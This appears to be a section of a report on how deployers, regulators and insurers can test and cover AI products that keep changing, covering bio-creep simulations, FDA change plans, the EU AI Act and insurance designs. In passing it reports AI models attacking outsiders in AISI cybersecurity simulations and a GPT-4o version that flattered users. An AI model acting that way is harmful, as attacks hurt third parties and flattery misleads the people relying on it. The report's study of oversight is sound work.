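Drug researchers call this gradual decline bio-creep, and it can happen when each new drug only has to be "not much worse" than the last one. Feng and colleagues studied whether it could also happen to medical AI by simulating updates to a product that predicts whether patients have a disease. They measured its sensitivity (the share of ill patients it classifies correctly) and its specificity (the share of healthy patients it classifies correctly). An update could pass if it was better on one measure and no more than 5 percentage points worse on the other.

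In one simulation, the developer proposed updates that were 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and alternated between the two measures. Each update looked like a reasonable trade, but every pair of updates made the product worse on both. In another simulation, the developer retrained the product as more patient data arrived, so most updates were improvements. The table gives the product's average sensitivity at the end of each simulation:

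| Rule for accepting an update | Updates that slowly get worse | Retraining on more data |
|---|---|---|
| Never accept one | 78.8% | 57.4% |
| Accept every one | No better than guessing | 95.8% |
| Compare it with the current version | 71.5% | 95.6% |
| Compare it with the first version | 77.9% | 95.8% |
| Compare it with every version accepted so far | 77.8% | 95.2% |

Comparing each update with the current version allowed sensitivity to fall by more than 7 points. Comparing it with the first version prevented most of that decline, but this rule is weak if the first version is poor, because an update can be much worse than the current version and still pass. In a third simulation, where updates improved for a while and then alternated between getting worse and getting better, sensitivity ended at 74.9% under this rule, compared with about 80% under the rules in the third and last rows.

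The rule in the last row avoids both problems. It compares an update with every version accepted so far, starting with the oldest, and rejects the update as soon as it loses one comparison. The rule also limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 over any 15 consecutive rounds. Each test uses part of that allowance, which becomes available again once the test is far enough in the past.

These results show that bio-creep is possible, but not how common it is in real products. In the first simulation, Feng and colleagues chose updates that would produce it. Their rules work best when the patients and the data stay much the same, which was not true of the Scottish mammograms. When they simulated conditions in which the better version kept changing, the strict rule did slightly worse on average than never updating. A later paper, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms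 in non-stationary settings* (2020), develops rules for data that change over time.

Feng and colleagues doubt that any automatic rule can both prevent bad approvals indefinitely and approve good updates quickly. They suggest that experts could review the product thoroughly every couple of years, with automatic tests in between. The simplest precaution for a deployer is to keep the first version's results and compare each new version with both the first version and the one it replaces.

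### The cost of freezing a version

A deployer who refused all updates would avoid most of this work but would also miss updates that repair faults. In the retraining simulation, the version that never changed identified 57.4% of ill patients, while every rule that allowed updates ended above 95%. Careful testing delayed good updates, so sensitivity averaged over the whole simulation was 82.5% under the strictest rule, compared with 92.2% when the product accepted every update immediately.

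A new version of a model can be safer or more dangerous than the one before it. In AISI's cybersecurity simulations, Mythos 5.1 attacked outsiders far less often than Mythos 5, so a deployer that stayed on Mythos 5 may have kept the more dangerous version. But OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked far more often than its earlier GPT-5.5.

A rule that requires evidence before any update would delay urgent repairs. OpenAI's change to GPT-4o's instructions on the Sunday night was itself an update, and testing it for a month would have left people with the faulty version for longer. A deployer could allow emergency repairs immediately and require the tests afterwards. Returning to an earlier version is easier to justify because the deployer already has evidence about it, though a security flaw discovered since then could still make that version unsafe.

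An AI's surroundings can also change while the AI itself is frozen. Mia stayed the same throughout the Scottish study, but its recall rate tripled. A frozen chatbot would similarly keep giving old medical advice after the guidelines changed.

Still, a deployer that freezes a version for a few months gains time to test the next one and can compare rival products more easily. Feng and colleagues note that drug and device makers have sometimes changed their products partly to make it harder for competitors to compare against them.

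The strongest reply to this problem is that AI tests can be repeated quickly. The Swedish trial took almost five years from its first patient to its full results, whereas a maker can run thousands of stored mammograms through a new version in days. But a quick test usually measures a stand-in, such as a risk score, instead of what happens to patients. It also covers only the faults its designers thought to check for, and the tests of GPT-4o did not include one for flattery.

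### Which evidence carries over

Drug regulators already have a method for cases where old evidence only partly applies. They may ask for a bridging study, a smaller study that connects the original trial to changed circumstances. The Norwegian comparison does something similar for Transpara. How much testing an AI update needs depends on the evidence the deployer already has:

| Evidence about the old version | Does it apply to the new one? |
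|---|---|
| A trial showing that patients do better | Partly, if tests on the same cases show that the new version gives similar results and staff use it in the same way |
| A measured error rate | Only if the change could not affect the output; otherwise the deployer must measure it again |
| A successful attack or a known fault | As a warning, until a test shows that the developer has fixed it |
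| A failure to find any faults | Hardly, because the update may have introduced new ones |
| Stored test cases with correct answers | Yes, but they become less useful as patients and equipment change, or if the developer trains on them |
| An audit of how the developer tests its updates | Yes, until the developer changes its procedures |

Evidence about how a developer tests its updates may be the most valuable kind for a product that changes every month, because a deployer cannot examine each version in depth, but it is indirect. OpenAI had an established procedure for testing updates to GPT-4o, and an auditor could have confirmed that the company followed it. To learn more, the auditor would have had to ask which faults the tests could not detect and what happened when the expert testers disagreed with the scores.

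Liability insurers have a further problem, because their best evidence is usually past claims. They normally offer limited cover for a new risk and expand it as they learn from losses. Trout and colleagues argue that this won't work for advanced AI, since the products change faster than insurers can collect claims. A lawsuit may take years to settle, and the insurer would then learn about a version that no customer still uses. Insurers also often set prices for a year at a time. If the product changes monthly, the tests behind the price will be 12 versions out of date at renewal, unless the insurer asks for new results during the year.

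## What rules exist for products that change after approval?

An insurer that wanted new test results during the year could borrow from existing rules. Regulators of medical devices, health apps and biological drugs have each had to decide which changes need new evidence, who judges it and how long that may take.

### The US change plan

In the United States, the maker of an AI medical device normally needs a new FDA submission before releasing a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) covers the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024. The median review took 151 days under section 510(k) and 372 days on the De Novo route, which is for devices without a similar predecessor. At the 510(k) median, a maker that improved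 its product every month would have about five newer versions by the time the FDA cleared the first.

A law passed in December 2022 lets makers avoid that wait. The maker submits a change plan along with the device, and if the FDA authorises it, the maker can release the listed updates without asking again. The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which the agency finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025. A plan has three parts:

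- The description of modifications lists each planned change, how often the maker expects to make it, whether it installs automatically, and whether every hospital gets the same version.
- The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it, with pass marks fixed in advance.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change by itself and of all the changes together.

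The FDA advises makers to list only a few specific changes that they can test, and none may alter the device's intended use. Makers should compare each new version with both the original and the latest one, which is a simple precaution against bio-creep. If an update fails its tests and the maker cannot resolve the cause, the maker must record the failure and withhold the update.

The guidance illustrates this with imaginary products, including intensive care software that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its plan allows the maker to retrain the software on more data to reduce false alarms, provided that it stays almost as good as the original at detecting real emergencies. The maker retrains it, meets both targets, updates the label, tells users and releases the new version.

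The maker later retrains the software again and finds that it can also predict instability before it begins. The maker would need a new submission to advertise this ability, even though the software performs its original function no worse than before, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions. In another example, the maker of ventilator software also needs a new submission because it makes a change listed in its plan but checks the results against a different reference standard from the one it had promised to use.

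Under this system, the FDA judges the plan but leaves the maker to judge each update, and it does not intend to re-examine updates that followed the plan. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that a maker that departs from its plan takes a legal risk, because the FDA could treat the device as adulterated or misbranded.

### Fibresolve's second version

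IMVARIA's Fibresolve shows how a real plan can work. It analyses CT scans to help doctors distinguish idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs, from similar conditions. The FDA authorised the first version in 2024. The second version also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If that information is missing, the product uses the first version instead.

Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The plan required the new version to be no more than 10 percentage points worse on either of two measures:

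| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease correctly identified | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Patients without it correctly ruled out | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 passed easily, but the test was not very demanding. A fall of 10 points from 41.0% would have meant missing about a quarter of the cases that version 1 had found. The apparent improvement in finding the disease comes from three extra patients. IMVARIA had already validated version 1 on these 300 patients, so it knew how that version performed on them, although it did not train either version on their scans. Some of the paper's authors work for the company.

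This comparison is still useful to insurers and other payers, because it shows that the update probably did little harm and it required no new patients. But they would want to read the plan before relying on the result, because a maker that chooses a wide margin can pass its own test with a noticeably worse product.

### How many devices have a plan?

Few makers use change plans so far, though the counts conflict. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found plans for 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%). Almarie and colleagues counted 28 among the 168 devices from 2024 (16.7%). The consultancy Innolitics, in its *2025 Year in Review*, counted 30 among 295 clearances in 2025 (10%).

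The last two counts add up to 58 plans in two years, more than Dabek's team found in three. Poor public records may partly explain the discrepancy. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* reports that the FDA's database and its summaries of individual devices did not match for 9 of 34 radiology products with plans. Use of the plans seems to be growing, since the FDA cleared 22 of those 34 products in 2025.

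Outsiders also see little of what the plans contain. The public summaries of the radiology products contained nothing about continuous monitoring or how much a product's performance would have to drift before the maker retrained it. Dabek's team found that 74% of plans included a method for notifying users. Of those, 70% relied on changes to the label or instructions and 30% on writing to users directly. A hospital might therefore have to check the label or instructions to learn that a product had received an authorised update.

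Some companies want less review than this. In October 2025 Harrison.ai, which makes radiology software, asked the FDA to exempt certain radiology AI from section 510(k). *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the agency refused in April 2026, citing variable performance, false results and the limits of monitoring after sale. Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, reports that the FDA suggested change plans instead and doubted that one clearance shows a maker is proficient at developing such devices. Insurers should likewise doubt that a developer's good record makes it unnecessary to test its new versions.

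### Generative AI and changes without an update

Change plans suit a product that does one narrow task and whose maker controls all of it. A medical chatbot built on another company's model handles a wider range of tasks, and its maker doesn't control the model. In August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* to seek comments on how it might regulate such products. The paper sets no policy, and the comment period closed on October 19.

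*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), a law firm's analysis of the paper, points out that a generative product's performance may drift even if nobody has deliberately modified it. A rule that requires evidence only after each update would miss this drift. The FDA therefore suggests repeating the original benchmarks periodically, having clinicians review samples of real use, and watching for declining performance. In return, the agency might accept more uncertainty before sale. Lenz doubts that it would accept much more, because it has been reluctant to make that trade for other devices, and some of the monitoring ideas may need new legal powers.

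In its discussion paper, the FDA asks a separate question about updates to outside models, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*. The FDA also asks whether software could do some of the monitoring. That would make frequent checks affordable, but someone would then have to check the monitoring software. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that the change plan guidance sets no standard for validating a language model that grades test results, and proposes an independent clinical evaluation of any update that a maker chose based on such a model's grades.

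### Germany and the European Union

Germany's rule is the most relevant to payers, because whether insurers pay for an app depends on its listing in the official directory. A maker must promptly report any significant change to a listed app, whether the listing is provisional or permanent. A change is significant if it affects the information in the directory or the conditions for being listed, including safety, data protection and the evidence that the app helps patients. The maker decides whether a change is significant. Once the maker reports one, the regulator has three months to decide whether to keep, amend or remove the listing.

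Three months is faster than a typical FDA review but too slow for monthly updates of any size. The arrangement also depends on the maker's honesty, since insurers cannot easily tell whether an app has changed.

The EU's AI Act covers many more products. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) contrasts it with the American approach, which leaves such rules to the agency for each sector. Providers of "high-risk" AI must show that it meets the Act's requirements before they sell it, and again after a "substantial modification". A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance or changes the system's purpose. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider described in advance do not count. This exception resembles the US change plan.

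The main difference is who approves the description of planned changes. For most uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring, the provider assesses its own system, so no regulator has to see the planned changes in advance. An outside body assesses some other systems. The Act sets no general deadline for a reassessment, which could take anywhere from a few hours to months, depending on how careful the provider is.

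The Act also covers changes made by organizations other than the provider. A hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's legal duties. Providers and their suppliers must agree in writing on what information and technical access the supplier will give. A provider with enough bargaining power could use this agreement to require a model developer to announce its updates.

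None of the high-risk duties apply yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. Most systems on sale before those dates will be exempt until their design changes significantly. That gives makers a reason to delay large updates or describe them as small ones.

### Biological drugs

Some medicines also change after approval. Biological drugs such as antibodies come from living cells, and a new cell culture, tank or purification step can slightly alter the product. Manufacturers regularly make such changes, and regulators do not require a new clinical trial for each one.

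They ask instead for a comparability exercise under ICH Q5E, an international guideline from 2004. The manufacturer first runs laboratory tests to compare the drug made before the change with the drug made after it, measuring features such as structure, purity and biological activity. If the results leave doubt about safety or efficacy, the manufacturer moves on to animal studies or tests in patients. The two products must be similar enough that the old clinical evidence still predicts how the new one will behave, but they need not be identical.

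The FDA requires a longer wait for riskier changes. Manufacturers report minor changes once a year. For many moderate changes, they must give the FDA 30 days' notice before shipping the changed product. Major changes need approval first, and the FDA aims to decide within four months.

Sometimes a changed product fails the comparison with the original. Genzyme made Myozyme, a treatment for the rare muscle disorder Pompe disease, in 160-litre tanks and wanted to move to 2,000-litre ones. In 2008 the FDA decided that the sugar molecules on the drug from the larger tanks differed too much from those on the original, so it required a separate application. It approved the new version in 2010 under another name, Lumizyme. Regulators in many other countries had accepted the larger-scale product as the same drug, so even experts with good laboratory data can disagree about whether a product is still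 the same as the one tested in the trial.

A comparison can also miss a rare harm. In 1998 Johnson & Johnson changed the formula of Eprex, an anaemia drug sold outside the United States, replacing a stabiliser made from human blood because it was a possible source of infection. Over the next few years, some patients developed antibodies that stopped their bodies from making red blood cells. In 2004 Bennett and colleagues estimated the rate at about 18 cases per 100,000 patient-years among people who injected the new formula under the skin. By the rule of three, a study would have needed almost 17,000 patient-years without a case to rule out a rate that high.

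An insurer of AI products could copy the stepwise approach by requiring cheap tests for every update and trials only where those tests leave doubt. The laboratory stage would be harder to copy, because drug makers know from long experience which measurements tend to predict trouble, but nobody can inspect a language model's altered parameters and predict with similar confidence how its medical advice will change.

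### What happens in the middle of an insurance policy

Insurance contracts usually last a year, and the insurer asks about the risk when it sells the policy and again at renewal. What the customer must report in between depends on the country and the contract. English law requires customers to give a fair account of the risk before each renewal, but they generally don't have to report later changes unless the policy says so. German law is stricter, forbidding customers to increase the insured risk without the insurer's consent and requiring them to report an increase caused by someone else once they learn of it.

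Changing an AI product's model could well count as an increase in risk, but courts have had few chances to decide which AI updates do. Even under the German rule, a hospital cannot report an update if its supplier didn't tell it about the change.

Policies can also require the customer to maintain certain safeguards, as some cyber insurance policies have. Cottage Health, a Californian hospital group, settled a patients' lawsuit for about $4.1 million after a data breach in 2013. Its insurer, Columbia Casualty, sued in 2015 to get the money back, arguing that Cottage had not kept up the security measures described in its application. A court dismissed that first suit without deciding whether the insurer was right, because the policy required the two sides to try mediation first. An insurer could easily make a similar argument against a hospital that had promised human review of every AI recommendation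 and later dropped it.

English law limits the effect of such conditions. A breach normally suspends the insurer's duty to pay only until the customer fixes it. The insurer also cannot usually refuse a claim if the breach could not have made that particular loss more likely. For example, a lapse in a chatbot's privacy filter should not allow an insurer to refuse a hospital's claim over a wrong diagnosis.

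A price set for the year can also become too low when an update makes the product riskier. Suppose an insurer expects a product to cause $100,000 of losses a year and charges $120,000. After three months, an update doubles the risk. The expected loss for the year rises to $175,000, and the insurer cannot raise its price until renewal unless the contract allows it. The insurer could charge everyone more to allow for bad updates, but deployers that test their updates would then pay for deployers that don't.

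The customer's use of the product can also grow while the product's error rate stays the same. Trout and colleagues report that the length of tasks AI agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. At that pace, agents could handle tasks eight times as long by the end of a one-year policy, and a mistake in a longer task may cost more.

The quarterly tests in AIUC-1, the standard for AI agents, only partly close the gap. If a product changes every month, four tests a year can cover at most four of its 12 versions. They would also miss most brief faults. The flattering version of GPT-4o was in use for about five days, so a test on a random day each quarter would have had roughly a 1 in 18 chance of falling in that period.

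### What continuous monitoring would need from developers

Trout and colleagues want insurers to require regular tests and to work with model developers to track how customers use AI and whether their safeguards are in place. Developers would have to be involved because deployers usually lack the necessary information. At a minimum, a developer would need to:

- label every output with the exact version that produced it, including the safeguards in force;
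- announce changes before they take effect, with an exception for urgent repairs;
- keep the old version available long enough for customers to compare the two and go back if necessary;
- report incidents together with the amount of use, so that an insurer can work out a rate.

Shared data matter because most deployers are too small to notice a change in a rare error. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 1 conversation in 1,000, and an update doubles that rate. A reviewer who checks 10,000 conversations a month should find about 10 dangerous answers a month before the update and 20 after it. If the reviewer raises an alarm at 17 or more, they have a 78% chance of catching the change in the first month and will raise a false alarm about once every three years.

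A clinic with 1,000 conversations a month should find, on average, one dangerous answer before the update and two after it. If its alarm is set to go off at four dangerous answers in a month, it has a 14% chance of catching the change each month. Ten such clinics could do as well as the larger reviewer by pooling their records. But checking 10,000 conversations at five minutes each would take more than 800 hours a month, so they would need software to select the suspicious ones.

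Developers have reasons to refuse. The conversations may contain patients' private information, details of safeguards can help attackers, and a record of dangerous answers could become evidence in a lawsuit. An insurer could accept incident totals instead of transcripts. This would protect patients' privacy, but the insurer would have to rely on the developer's judgment of what counts as an incident.

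### Four ways to write the cover

An insurer could write a policy for a changing product in at least four ways. Suppose a hospital buys a chatbot from a seller that built it on another company's model. On March 1 that company changes the model without renaming it or giving notice. On March 20 the chatbot tells a patient to ignore the signs of a stroke, and the patient later sues.

| Design | Is the hospital covered on March 20? | Main weakness |
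|---|---|---|
| Cover tied to one version | No, because the insured version is no longer in use | A deployer can lose its cover without knowing |
| Cover under a change plan | Only if the plan listed this change and the seller tested it | The seller cannot plan or test changes that it doesn't hear about |
| Retesting after set triggers | Probably, because nobody knew that a test was due | A change that nobody notices triggers no test |
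| Cover that lapses unless monitoring data arrive | Yes, if the data kept arriving | The data may arrive on time and still not reveal the fault |

Covering only one version gives the insurer the clearest evidence, because it knows exactly what it tested. This suits software that a hospital installs on its own computers and updates when it chooses. For a product that runs on someone else's servers, the insurer could add a grace period. American car insurers do this when a customer buys another car, which the old policy typically covers for a few weeks. A 30-day grace period would have protected the hospital on March 20, but the protection would have lapsed at the end of the month if nobody had discovered the change.

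A change plan would let good updates through quickly, and the seller would know in advance which tests count. It works best for a product like Fibresolve, whose maker controls every part. Even then, the plan can only include tests for faults that somebody thought of. OpenAI could have written a thorough plan for GPT-4o in early 2025 and still had no test for flattery. An insurer would also have to decide whether to let the seller grade its own tests, as the FDA does, or pay someone else to grade them.

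It costs less to retest only after set triggers, such as a new model, a new source of data, upgraded equipment or a jump in complaints. The deployer can look for unannounced changes by asking the product the same 200 questions every day. If an update alters 2% of answers, there is about a 98% chance that at least one of the 200 will change. This works well for software that always gives the same answer to the same question. A chatbot may word its answers differently each time, so the deployer would have to ask each question repeatedly and compare the patterns. In either case, the deployer would learn only that the product had changed and would still have to find out whether it had become worse.

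Making insurance cover depend on monitoring data gives everyone involved a constant incentive to keep the data coming, but ending cover completely is a harsh penalty for a late report. A software fault at the seller could leave a hundred hospitals uninsured overnight, even though their chatbots were as safe as the day before. Injured patients could then go uncompensated if a hospital could not pay for the harm it caused. An insurer could instead raise the hospital's share of each claim until the data resumed, and end the cover only after a warning and a fixed period.

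An insurer would probably combine these designs, using a change plan for routine updates and retesting for the rest. But all four work badly when the model's developer doesn't disclose changes. A large hospital group might negotiate a contract that requires the seller to give notice of changes, but the seller would need the same promise from the developer. A clinic that subscribes to a chatbot month to month is unlikely to negotiate either promise, so its insurer would have to obtain the developer's promise on behalf of all the insurer's customers.
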